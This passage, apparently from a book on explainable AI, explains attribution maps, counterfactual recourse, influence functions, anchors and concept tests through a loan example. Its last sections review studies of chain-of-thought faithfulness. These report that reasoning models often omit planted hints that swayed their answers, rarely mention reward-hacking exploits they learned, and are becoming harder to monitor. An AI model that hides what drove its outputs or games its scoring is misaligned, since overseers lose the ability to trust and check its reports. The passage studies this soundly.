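An image has too many pixels for a bar chart, so programs display the scores as colors over the image. The simplest heatmap shows each pixel's gradient, which is how fast the model's output for a label such as "dog" changes as that pixel changes.

However, a slope describes only small changes. The slope for the applicant's debt is −1, which does not reflect the penalty. Neural networks have a similar problem when the evidence is already overwhelming. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) describes a network with one input, whose output rises from 0 to 1 as the input does and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, so the only input gets no credit for the output.

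Their remedy, called integrated gradients, adds up slopes along the way from a reference image to the real one. Picture a black image that brightens in small, equal steps until it becomes the photograph. The program calculates every pixel's slope at each step, averages them, and multiplies the average by the pixel's total change:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

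Here $x$ is the photograph, $x'$ is the reference image, $F$ is the output and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the photograph. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually came within 5% of the exact value. They advise developers to check that the scores sum to the difference between the outputs for the photograph and the reference, as they should for a network without sudden jumps. The loan model fails this check because its penalty arrives as a jump. Its slopes give scores of −5, −15 and −10, which sum to −30 instead of −40.

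Integrated gradients and SHAP can disagree even when each method's scores add up to the correct total. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the reference values are both 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because it remains the smaller input all along the path from the reference values. Shapley values give each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these results "somewhat subjective", but they also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its kind with certain desirable properties. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original claims. The paper gives four sets of conditions that do single out integrated gradients, though none of these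 proofs establishes which reference image to use.

The choice of reference matters as much for images as for loans. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image, because it contains no objects. But the formula multiplies by $x_i-x'_i$, so a black pixel always scores zero against it. Air looks black on a chest X-ray, so the dark area that reveals a collapsed lung would score close to zero, however much the model relied on it. Sarpong and Commey consider a black reference "almost always wrong" for images and prefer a blurred or average one.

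Grad-CAM works with larger regions. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, designed it for convolutional networks, which scan an image for local patterns. The last scanning layer produces a stack of coarse grids, each recording where some pattern occurs. Grad-CAM takes the slope of the label's score with respect to every cell in grid $A^k$ and averages these slopes into a weight $\alpha_k$. It then adds up the weighted grids and sets negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU:

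$$L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k\alpha_kA^k\Bigr)$$

In two of the networks they used, the grid was 14 by 14, so the smooth colouring over the picture comes from only 196 cells, stretched to fit. The map leaves out anything that counted against the label. According to Sarpong and Commey, the averaging step can also produce maps that do not match what the model did, and a later variant, HiResCAM, drops that step. Grad-CAM's main advantage is that its maps for "cat" and "dog" differ when a photograph contains both animals, whereas some finer-grained methods give nearly the same picture for either label.

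Occlusion is the easiest of these methods to explain. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over an image and watched how the output changed, to find out whether the network was recognising the object or just its surroundings. If the score for "dog" drops when a region is covered, that region mattered to the score.

For a loan, the equivalent of occlusion is to reset one feature at a time to its reference value. This counts the joint penalty for debt and lateness twice, because resetting either one removes all of it. When either of two features would have been enough on its own, occlusion instead understates their importance. If a photograph contains two dogs, covering one may barely change the score for "dog", so the heatmap highlights neither.

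The same applicant and the same formula can thus produce all of these attributions:

| Method and reference case | Income | Debt | Late payment | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, original reference case | −5 | −20 | −15 | −40 |
| SHAP, reference debt of 25 | −5 | 0 | −20 | −25 |
| SHAP, reference with one late payment | −5 | −25 | 0 | −30 |
| Integrated gradients, original reference case | −5 | −15 | −10 | −30 |
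| Occlusion, original reference case | −5 | −25 | −20 | −50 |

Only the integrated gradients row is faulty, because the method doesn't suit a formula with jumps. Income gets −5 everywhere because its effect doesn't depend on the other features and its reference value stays the same.

### What a bright region means

A bright region in a heatmap means that, according to the method, the model's output for one label depended on that part of the image, compared with a version that was black, blurred or covered. Viewers can easily read more into it than that. Checking whether the method is right about the model requires separate tests.

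People who see a region highlighted on a heatmap may assume they know what the model found there. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that grades diabetic eye disease, and the scores clustered on lesions in the retina, as a doctor would hope. But the scores were positive at the edges of the lesions and negative inside them, so the network seemed to be responding to the boundaries. A coarser map would have shown one bright spot over each lesion, and a doctor might well have assumed that the network judged lesions as she did.

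The best-known success of these methods has the same weakness. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. When the model mistook a husky for a wolf, LIME highlighted the snow. They showed explanations like this to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. Snow is easy to recognise as the wrong cue because it lies outside the animal. If the model had relied on fur colour, LIME would have highlighted the animal, and the explanation would have looked sensible.

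The model may still have used a region that looks dark on the heatmap, because Grad-CAM removes negative evidence and occlusion misses anything that has a substitute elsewhere in the image. Brightness doesn't measure confidence, because software often stretches the colours to fill the scale, so even a map of tiny contributions can have a red spot.

For text, a heatmap colours the words, which helps when inputs are short and outputs are simple. Sundararajan and colleagues found that a question-classifying network sensibly treated "how many" as a sign of a numerical answer, but also treated "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question. Colours cannot show how words combine, as when "not" reverses "good". Sarpong and Commey consider attribution for large language models mostly an open problem. Someone has to decide whether to explain one word of the answer or all of it, and whether to score words,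 sentences or whole documents in the prompt. The calculations also require a lot of computing power for models of that size.

### Choices to make before showing anyone the scores

Someone has to choose the neighbourhood, the reference case and the number of features to show. The software has defaults for all three, but they may be unrelated to the reader's question.

LIME's neighbourhood should cover changes the reader might really make. An applicant who could pay off 20 of their debt learns little from a slope that holds only for debts between 21 and 29. If the true relationship jumps somewhere in the wider range, a straight line is the wrong kind of explanation, and the engineer should be able to tell from the poor fit.

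The reference case should match the comparison the reader has in mind, and the screen should state it, for example "compared with a typical customer we approved". If the reader may want to contest the decision, the reference case should have a clean record, because the list omits any blemish the two share. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten things to report with every attribution. Most of the items are for other researchers, but every reader needs to know the comparison to interpret the scores.

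Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing as many features as the reader can handle, and used 6 or 10 in their experiments with people. Any cut-off leaves out some features. If the bank showed only the top one, the applicant would see her debt but not the late payment. With a line such as "other factors: −20", she would at least know that something was missing. Ranking by size is also a problem when the biggest contribution isn't the most useful one to know. Someone with a wrong entry in her file most needs to see that entry, however small its score.

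If those choices are made well, a full list of input scores helps an applicant contest the bank's decision. She can see which recorded inputs lowered her overall score relative to a stated comparison, and check them against her own papers. The list doesn't show whether a record is accurate or whether the bank is justified in counting it so heavily.

Scoring the inputs is less useful to the loan officer and the designer, who need to know how the model scores other values. Sarpong and Commey found published papers that treated a feature's score as the change in output from raising that feature by one unit. No standard method supports that reading without strong extra assumptions. If researchers make this mistake, we can't expect an applicant who wants to reapply to avoid it. She can't calculate from −5, −20 and −15 that a debt of 5 would get her the loan. Someone has to find that figure by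 trying changes and rerunning the model each time.

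## Explaining by counterfactuals, examples, rules and concepts

The applicant who wants to reapply needs to know what change would get her the loan. Finding a counterfactual explanation means searching for an input that would produce the output she wants. In a text, the change can be a single word. *iFlip* (2026) gives the example of a model that labels "The movie was boring" negative and "The movie was great" positive. The explanation is true even if the model is wrong about the film, because it concerns only what the model would do. Anyone who can run the model can check it by submitting the changed input.

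The applicant has an income of 35, a debt of 25 and one late payment, which gives her 20 points. Each of these would bring her to 50:

- an income of 65
- a debt of 5
- no late payment and a debt of 15

All three statements are true, but each would lead her to do something quite different. If the bank's letter has room for only one, the choice depends on how an engineer has defined the distance between two inputs.

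### Searching for the nearest input

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving counterfactuals to everyone subject to an automated decision, and the European Union's highest court has since pointed to explanations of this kind. Their ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. To find it, a program solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x').$$

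Here $x$ is the real input, $x'$ is the altered one, $f$ is the model and $y'$ is the output the person wants. The first term penalizes differing from that output, and the second penalizes changes to the real input. The program starts with a small $\lambda$ and raises it until the output is close enough to $y'$.

Searching for a counterfactual is much like training a model, except that the program holds the parameters fixed and adjusts the input, so the same software can do both. The search can get stuck at a point where every small step makes the result worse, so Wachter and colleagues start it from several random points and keep the best result.

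Their formula also penalises overshooting, although an applicant with 60 points gets the loan just as one with 50 does. *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) drops the penalty once the output is safely past the threshold. Both versions need the model's gradients. Other programs search without them, by trial and error. CFNOW, described in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), first finds any input that changes the output and then looks for one closer to the original.

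A counterfactual has to be a possible input as well as one close to the original. With photographs, the closest input that changes the model's output is often useless as an explanation. Wachter and colleagues point out that researchers who try to fool image classifiers solve almost the same problem, and that the changes they find are too faint for a person to see.

### What counts as near

The simplest distance adds up all the changes. If a thousand euros and a late payment each count as one unit, the income of 65 is 30 units away and the debt of 5 is 20 units away. Removing the late payment and paying off 10 thousand euros of debt comes to 11 units. The search would select this option because the formula treats erasing a late payment as no harder than repaying a thousand euros.

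Squaring the changes before adding them favours several small changes over one large one. If the late payment stays on the record, cutting debt by 20 gets the applicant to 50 points with a squared distance of 400. Raising income by 10 and cutting debt by 10 also gets her to 50 points, with a squared distance of only 200, but she would have to do two things instead of one.

Wachter and colleagues recommend adding up the absolute changes, after dividing each by how much that feature typically varies:

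$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

$\mathrm{MAD}_k$ is the median absolute deviation, the median distance between people's values for feature $k$ and their median. Using absolute changes tends to produce explanations that alter only a few features, and dividing by $\mathrm{MAD}_k$ puts features with different units on a common scale.

They tested this on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grades, entrance exam score and race. One student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. With plain squared distance, the counterfactual for an average prediction was a grade average of 8.4, which no student could have. With the recommended distance, it was an exam score of 34.9 and the same grades.

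The program also treated race as an ordinary number and returned fractions and negative values for it until the researchers restricted it to the two codes in the data. The counterfactuals for both Black students in the example then included being white, which showed that the model's predictions for them depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged can't show that race made no difference, because it describes only one of the ways to change the output.

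Even the recommended distance depends on who else is in the data. The table compares two invented banks that use the same loan formula. The median absolute deviation is 20 for income and 5 for debt at the first bank, and 5 for income and 20 for debt at the second.

| Change that reaches 50 | Unweighted distance | First bank | Second bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income 65 | 30 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Debt 5 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
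| Income 45 and debt 15 | 20 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| No late payment and debt 15 | 11 | undefined | undefined |

The first bank would tell the applicant to earn more and the second would tell her to owe less, although neither she nor the formula has changed. The last row is undefined because the formula divides by the median absolute deviation, which is zero because most customers have no late payments. Mothilal and colleagues avoid this problem for categorical features by counting any change as 1. A new degree then counts the same as a new job title, however much harder the degree is to get.

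### Offering several at once

One way to avoid choosing a single counterfactual is to show several. Wachter and colleagues recommend this because the nearest one may involve something the person can't change. DiCE, the method that Mothilal and colleagues introduced, searches for a whole set together. For $k$ counterfactuals $c_1,\dots,c_k$, it minimises

$$\frac1k\sum_i \mathrm{loss}\bigl(f(c_i),y\bigr)+\frac{\lambda_1}{k}\sum_i d(c_i,x)-\lambda_2\det K,\qquad K_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+d(c_i,c_j)}.$$

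The first two terms again reward reaching the wanted output $y$ and staying close to $x$. The determinant of $K$ rewards variety. For two counterfactuals a distance $d$ apart, it equals $1-1/(1+d)^2$, which is 0 if they are identical and approaches 1 as they move apart. After the search, the program undoes small, unnecessary numerical changes.

The three options at the start of this section would be much more useful to the loan applicant together than any one of them alone. She might have savings to pay off the debt, or know that the late payment was the bank's mistake.

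On four datasets, including loan and bail records, nearly all of DiCE's suggestions changed the output. They were more varied than those of simpler methods, but further from the original input. For one type of model on credit card data, *Simple Steps to Success* (2023) reports an average distance of about 35 to DiCE's suggestions and an average path length of about 7 for its own method. The competing method's designers ran this comparison, but they found the same trade-off that Mothilal and colleagues describe.

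Varied suggestions aren't necessarily sensible either. One of the models predicted whether people earned more than $50,000. For an unmarried 22-year-old woman with a high-school education, DiCE found that the prediction would change if she had a master's degree and were 65, married and male. This helps an auditor see what the model responds to, but it isn't useful as career advice.

DiCE lets users hold a feature constant or limit its range, which could have ruled out the change of sex. But limits on single features cannot rule out impossible combinations. More than a third of the suggestions that changed a person's education were infeasible, mostly because they added a degree without raising the person's age. Mothilal and colleagues removed these suggestions afterwards with a rule that linked education to age.

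### From a nearby case to something a person can do

Distance measures how different two records are, while the applicant cares about how hard it would be to get from one to the other. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as a person's ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs they can act on. They look for an action $a$ that solves

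$$\min_a\;\mathrm{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(x+a)=\text{approve}\quad\text{and}\quad a\in A(x),$$

where $A(x)$ is the set of changes open to someone with record $x$. Age and race are not in it. A person can gain a doctorate but can't lose one. To measure cost, Ustun and colleagues use percentiles. One of their formulas makes it harder to move from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income than from the 50th to the 55th.

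For linear models, which add up weighted features, their program either finds the easiest action or proves that none exists. An ordinary search that finds no action may have missed one. The proof matters because a model can leave people with no way to change its decision. In data on 30,000 credit card holders, Ustun and colleagues traced this problem to a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted. They suggest replacing it with one that covers only recent defaults.

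The loan model has a similar flaw. If the applicant had two late payments instead of one, she would score only 45 even with no debt, so she couldn't get the loan at her present income by repaying what she owes. If the bank counted only recent late payments, she could at least wait until hers no longer counted.

An applicant cannot undo a past late payment, but can have the record corrected if it is wrong. A program cannot tell a wrong entry from a right one, so someone has to decide whether the search may change such entries. This decision is easy to overlook. In an example by Ustun and colleagues, the suggestions for a 28-year-old include reducing the number of payments 30 to 59 days late from one to none, which is possible only if old entries expire.

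People's ability to reverse a model's decision also depends on whose data trained it. In another experiment, Ustun and colleagues left everyone under 35 out of the training data. The typical young adult refused by the resulting model would have needed to move at least one feature by 66 percentiles to be approved, compared with 14 percentiles when the training data included young people.

Ustun and colleagues still assume that changing one feature leaves the others unchanged. In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) object that a counterfactual describes the feature values a person needs but not the actions that would achieve them. In their example, a bank approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings comes to at least $225,000. Someone with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 is $25,000 short. The counterfactuals are a salary of $100,000 or savings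 of $30,000. But if people save 30% of what they earn, a raise of $10,000 also adds $3,000 to savings. Those savings add another $15,000 to the bank's total, so a salary of $85,000 is enough.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search for the action that takes the least effort instead of the nearest record. They use a causal model, a set of equations for how each feature depends on others. The program sets the features a person acts on, recalculates the features that depend on them, and then runs the bank's model. This separates features that a person can change directly, such as a bank balance, from those that change only as a consequence, such as a credit score.

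For the loan applicant, the consequences of a change can make approval harder or easier. If she sells her car to pay off debt and loses her evening job as a result, her income drops to 30, and she has to clear the whole debt to reach 50. If she instead gets a raise of 10 and puts a year's worth of it towards the debt (ignoring tax), her income is 45 and her debt 15, which is enough, whereas the simple counterfactual required a raise of 30.

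For 50 people with unfavourable predictions in German credit data, Karimi and colleagues found that actions from ordinary counterfactuals took on average 39% or 65% more effort than theirs, depending on the model. An ordinary counterfactual would have had one man wait six years, while their method suggested waiting one year and borrowing $800 less. But the percentages depend on their own measure of effort, and on causal equations that they estimated by fitting straight lines to the data. If the equations are wrong, the advice may be wrong too. Wachter and colleagues leave out causal models for this reason, and because someone checking a file for mistakes doesn't need one. An income figure can be wrong without any effect on savings.

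Even a correct causal model describes people in general. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) propose asking people, before any search, which features they cannot change and how hard the others would be to change. This can leave someone with no option. For example, if the applicant cannot earn more and can pay off at most 10, she can reach only 40 points. In their experiments, such hard limits could substantially reduce the share of recommendations that worked. The limits also revealed differences between social groups that were hidden when the program assumed everyone could do the same things. The lost recommendations were ones that people could not have followed, so the lower success rate is not a reason to avoid asking.

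### Advice that stops working

The applicant may need a year to pay off 20, and by then the bank may have retrained its model on newer data. Suppose the new model subtracts 12 points for a late payment instead of 10. She returns with a debt of 5 and scores 48, and the bank refuses her again, although she did exactly what it had told her to do in its letter.

Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) prove in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* that counterfactual advice closer to the original input is, on average, more likely to fail after a small random shift in the model. This is because the search stops as soon as it crosses the threshold, which leaves no margin. With a debt of 2, the applicant would have scored 51 under the new rule. Rawal and colleagues also found that advice could fail in practice when they retrained models on data from a later period, from another place or with corrected records.

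Advice can even stop working because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical company whose model has learned that good programmers often have a master's degree or a busy account on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Studying for the degree teaches people to program, but anyone can get a busy account by using a tool that posts automatically. If the company advises rejected candidates to be more active and enough of them use the tool, activity no longer indicates skill, and the next version of the model no longer uses it.

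König and colleagues simulated this process with data on college grades. Among people who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice, the acceptance rate fell by nearly 80% once the model had learned from their new records. It did not fall among people who were advised to make only changes that improved their performance. The researchers had deliberately made the superficial change easier, so the result shows that such advice can fail badly, but not how often it does. They recommend suggesting only changes that make people better qualified. To do this, a bank has to know what causes people to repay, which its model may not have learned.

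The surest protection is for the organisation to promise to honour its explanation even if the model changes. Wachter and colleagues suggest that it could keep the old model for people who have received an explanation, or agree by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated terms within a certain period. Without such a promise, the letter should say that the figure of 5 applies only to the current model.

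### Similar cases and prototypes

A program can also explain a decision by showing the applicant real customers instead of an altered version of herself. The simplest method retrieves the past records most similar to hers, comparing either the features themselves or a network's internal representation of them, so she can see what happened to people like her. A loan officer will find this familiar, because people in many professions reason from earlier cases.

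The weakness of explaining by example is that the reader has to work out which similarities mattered. A customer with an income of 50, a debt of 20 and one late payment scored exactly 50 and got the loan. Someone who sees only that record could conclude that a late payment does no harm. *Comparables XAI* (2026) proposes adjusting each example step by step until it matches the case in question, much as estate agents adjust the prices of comparable houses. Reducing this customer's income to 35 lowers his score by 15 points. Raising his debt to 25 triggers the further penalty and takes away another 15, which gives the applicant's score of 20.

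Prototypes summarise a whole dataset or group. Mothilal and colleagues mention MMD-critic, a method that picks a small set of real records as prototypes, so that their overall pattern resembles that of the full data. It also picks criticisms, which are real records that the prototypes represent badly. A designer could look at five typical refused customers and three unusual ones, perhaps including someone with a high income and a very large debt, and ask whether the refusal letter would make sense to all of them.

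Prototypes can fail as explanations because they may describe the data rather than the model. A typical refused customer might be 24 years old even though the model never uses age. The examples are also real customers' records, so a bank can't show one customer's finances to another without disguising them.

### Which training examples mattered

A similar record may have had no effect on the model. Influence functions, which engineers borrowed from statistics, estimate how much an output depends on each record in the training data. The direct way to find out would be to delete a record, retrain the model and compare the outputs, but nobody can do this for millions of records. An influence function approximates the result from the trained model:

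$$\text{change in } f(x)\text{ after deleting }z\;\approx\;\frac1n\,\nabla f(x)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z)$$

Here $n$ is the number of training records and $L(z)$ is the model's error on record $z$. The gradient $\nabla L(z)$ shows how that error changes with the parameters, and so how strongly the record affected them during training. $H$ measures how strongly the training data as a whole constrain the parameters. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ shows how the output for $x$ changes with the parameters.

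If the loan model learned its further penalty from only ten past borrowers with both high debt and a late payment, those ten should rank near the top of the list for the applicant's score. An engineer could look them up and might discover that two of the defaults were clerical errors. Attributions and counterfactuals would not have led the engineer to those errors, because both methods take the trained model as given.

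The formula assumes that training ended at the exact point of lowest error and that the error rises smoothly around that point. Both assumptions are generally false for large neural networks, so the estimates can differ considerably from the results of retraining. When hundreds of records resemble one another, deleting any one of them changes little, so each appears unimportant even if together they determined the outcome. A list of other people's loans is also of little use to the applicant.

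### Rules that hold for one case, or nearly everywhere

Ustun and colleagues describe anchors as subsets of features that fix a model's prediction. The inventors of LIME developed the best-known method for finding them. The method keeps some of the applicant's values, replaces the others with values from other people, and records how often the prediction stays the same. It searches for a short rule under which the prediction stays the same often enough, for example 95% of the time, and prioritizes rules that apply to many people.

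For the applicant, an anchor might be "debt above 20 and at least one late payment". The model refuses anyone who fits this description and earns 60 or less, so the rule is very reliable if few customers earn more than that. The anchor shows the applicant which facts were enough for a refusal and, unlike a LIME score, specifies where it applies.

Readers can easily assume that the outcome will change whenever the rule doesn't apply. The applicant might think she will get the loan once the rule no longer describes her, but with a debt of 20 she would score only 35. The reliability figure also depends on which values the program substitutes, so a figure based on values from the bank's ordinary customers may not hold for a branch in a rich neighbourhood.

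A surrogate decision tree is meant to describe the whole model. An engineer runs many inputs through the model and trains a small tree of yes-or-no questions to predict its outputs. For the loan model, the tree might check for a late payment, then check whether debt is above 20, and predict a refusal if both are true. A designer can read this in a minute and get a good idea of how the bank sorts its applicants.

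But the tree would refuse someone with an income of 65, a debt of 25 and one late payment, whom the real model approves. A tree is also hard to fit to the model's rule for customers who have never paid late, which is to approve them if their income exceeds their debt by at least 20. A tree that tests one feature at a time can only approximate this rule with a long series of tests.

Engineers measure how often the tree and the model make the same prediction. Even if they agree on 95% of customers, the other 5% may be mostly people close to the threshold, who are among those most likely to ask for a reason. Mothilal and colleagues warn that explanations taken from a simpler stand-in are not guaranteed to be faithful to the original model, and Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanation applies fully here.

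### Testing for a concept

Every method so far describes a model in terms of its inputs or its training records. For an image, the inputs are pixels, while people think in terms of things like snow or fur. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) lets someone choose a concept and test whether a network's output responds to it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, such as snow, and a set of random pictures.
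2. Run both sets through the network and record the activity in one of its layers as a list of numbers for each picture.
3. Train a simple linear classifier to separate the two sets. The direction in which it moves from random pictures towards snow is the concept vector $v$.
4. For each picture of a wolf, calculate whether the network's score for "wolf" would rise if the layer's activity moved slightly in the direction $v$.

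The TCAV score is the share of wolf pictures for which the network's output for "wolf" would rise if the chosen layer's activity moved slightly in the concept's direction, $v$. These are the pictures $x$ for which $\nabla h(a(x))\cdot v>0$, where $a(x)$ is the layer's activity and $h$ is the rest of the network, which turns that activity into the "wolf" output. To rule out chance, the engineer repeats the procedure with other random pictures, and with random pictures in place of the concept examples.

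With TCAV, an engineer could collect pictures of white fur and test whether the network relies on fur colour, which a heatmap cannot show. People without technical training can understand questions of this kind, such as "Does snow matter to how the model recognises wolves?", and even propose their own.

The result depends on the quality of the example pictures. If most of the snow photographs also show pine trees, the vector may partly represent trees. The method also tests only the concepts that someone thought of. The score reflects how many wolf pictures a concept affects but not how strongly, so a concept with a tiny effect on every picture gets a perfect score. Finally, the method requires access to the network's layers.

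### Matching the methods to questions

The table lists questions that each kind of explanation could answer for three readers. The adviser's client gets the model's output through a professional, such as a mortgage broker who uses the loan model to suggest where to apply. The last row assumes that the lender also uses a network to check photographs of identity documents.

| Explanation | Designer | Adviser's client | Affected person |
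|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | Which small differences between applicants change the outcome? | Would the advice change if I waited for my raise? | What would have got me the loan? |
| Similar cases and prototypes | What do typical and unusual refusals look like? | What happened to people like me? | Did anyone in my position get a loan? |
| Influence functions | Which past loans produced this penalty? | Does this advice depend on a few odd cases? | Did errors in other people's records affect my score? |
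| Anchors | When can the screen state a firm rule? | Which of my details settle the matter? | Which facts were enough to refuse me? |
| Surrogate trees | Roughly how does the model sort applicants? | What does the broker's tool generally look at? | None, since the tree may be wrong about one person |
| Concept vectors | Does glare affect whether the checker accepts a document? | Does the checker generally react to old-style documents? | None, since the score describes many pictures together |

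## Explanations written by language models

Most of these methods produce numbers, records or lists, which somebody still has to turn into text an applicant can read. Language models can write that text, and they can also write explanations without another method. Prose suits people who are not engineers because it has no axes or colour scale to learn, and because it can express relations that a bar chart can't. For example, "Your debt was above 20 and you had paid late, and together these lowered your score by another 10 points" describes a joint penalty that SHAP divides between two bars. If the text comes from a chatbot, the applicant can also ask a follow-up question.

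Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a language model that reads applications and recommends whether to approve them. The applicant receives the sentence "We refused your application because your debt is high for your income." Four procedures could have produced it:

- A language model reworded the output of another method, such as SHAP.
- The bank's model gave its answer and wrote a justification afterwards.
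- The bank's model wrote out its reasoning first and then gave its answer.
- A second model translated the first model's internal activity into text.

The sentence reads the same in all four cases, so its wording doesn't show whether debt caused the refusal. Strictly speaking, only rewording and translation are post-hoc explanations from a separate procedure. The model itself produces justifications and written reasoning, but people use them as explanations too.

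### Rewording scores and justifying answers

An engineer can put an explanation method's output in a prompt and ask a language model to restate it in plain language. The method may be wrong about the model, and the text may be wrong about the method's output. Given the SHAP scores for the original loan formula, a language model could correctly write that debt lowered the applicant's score most, compared with the reference case. But it could also mistake debt's SHAP score for the number of points she would gain by reducing her debt. Or it could add that people with large debts often struggle to repay, which sounds like a reason but appears nowhere in the SHAP scores. A program can compare the numbers in the text with those in the prompt, but added remarks are harder to catch.

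*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) takes a related approach, using highlighted parts of the input to guide the writing of explanations. The thesis distinguishes faithfulness, which is whether an explanation matches how the model reached its output, from plausibility, which is whether it seems coherent and understandable to people. An explanation can be readable and persuasive without being faithful.

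The risk of a misleading explanation is greatest when a language model writes it after giving its answer. When someone asks the model why it gave that answer, it receives the conversation, including the answer, and generates a likely continuation. No step in this procedure checks what happened inside the network when it produced the answer. People who write about refused loans usually mention debt, so a model trained on their writing will tend to mention debt too, even if it refused a loan because of the applicant's postcode.

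The justification may still be right, and the bank can check some of it. If high debt decided the outcome, the model should approve the same application with a much lower debt. An engineer could also change "refuse" to "approve" in the transcript and ask for the reasons again. If the model justifies an approval it never gave just as smoothly, its justifications depend on the answer in the transcript, and the applicant can learn little from them about how the model reached its original decision.

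### Reasoning written before the answer

Many language models now write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. A language model generates text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what came before. The steps are therefore part of the input when the model writes its answer and can influence that answer, unlike a justification written afterward.

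A model's written reasoning may have only a slight influence on its answer, because the model can still use the original question and much of its calculation takes place inside the network without appearing in the text. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), a study of written reasoning, describes how Lanham and colleagues measured this influence in Claude models. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. Answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others.

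One remedy is to have the model write its reasoning as a computer program and then run the program to get the answer. The steps then determine the result. But this works only for questions that can be put into code, and the program doesn't show why the model chose those steps.

### Planting a hint

To test whether a model's written reasoning is faithful, researchers usually ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the answer changes to match the hint, the hint presumably caused the change, and faithful reasoning should mention it. For the bank's model, the hint could be a note on the file reading "My colleague thinks we should refuse this one." If the note turns an approval into a refusal but the reasoning mentions only debt, the reasoning has left out what changed the decision.

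In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a test of whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They added misleading cues to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority or a pattern in the position of the correct answers. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the written reasoning never mentioned them. The models they tested predate today's reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of steps.

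In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length, like fluency, is a poor guide to faithfulness. Young reports that Chen and colleagues also studied models that had learned during training to exploit flaws in how their answers were scored. The models' reasoning mentioned those exploits less than 2% of the time.

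Young extended the hint test to 12 reasoning models whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six hints, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of these cases in which the written reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. It also varied by hint, and was only 53.9% for hints that invited the model to agree with a suggested answer. A bank that wants to use written reasoning as an explanation would therefore have to test its own model with the kinds of influence it is worried about.

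Many products show users only the final answer, or the answer with a short explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the reasoning and the visible answer in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced the model:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 0.5% | 11.8% |

In more than half the cases, a reader could have found the hint in the reasoning but not in the answer. This doesn't prove that the models conceal anything, since an answer is usually shorter than the reasoning and has to leave things out. The counts also come from a keyword search, which would include passages that mention a hint only to dismiss it. Whatever the cause, the text the applicant sees lacks the information that changed her result.

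The percentages depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. Young cites an earlier comparison in which three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026), in which a model has to choose between two options after reading a background detail, uses a stricter procedure that doesn't count a mere mention of the detail. A second language model quotes every passage of the reasoning that relates to the detail, then judges from those quotations alone whether the detail drove the recommendation.

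Even a perfect score would have limited meaning, because the test covers only influences that a researcher thought to plant. Reasoning that mentions the colleague's note, for example, might still leave out the postcode.

Written reasoning may also be getting less informative. In December 2026, Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* said that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, had become more concerned about this. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

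Some researchers argue that a model's written reasoning is useful for monitoring even when it is incomplete, because it can reveal many problems without exactly matching the model's internal calculation. This is a good argument for a safety team that reads thousands of transcripts to catch some of the bad ones. It is much weaker for an applicant who has been refused and needs the explanation of that one decision to be correct.

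### Text from a model's internal activity

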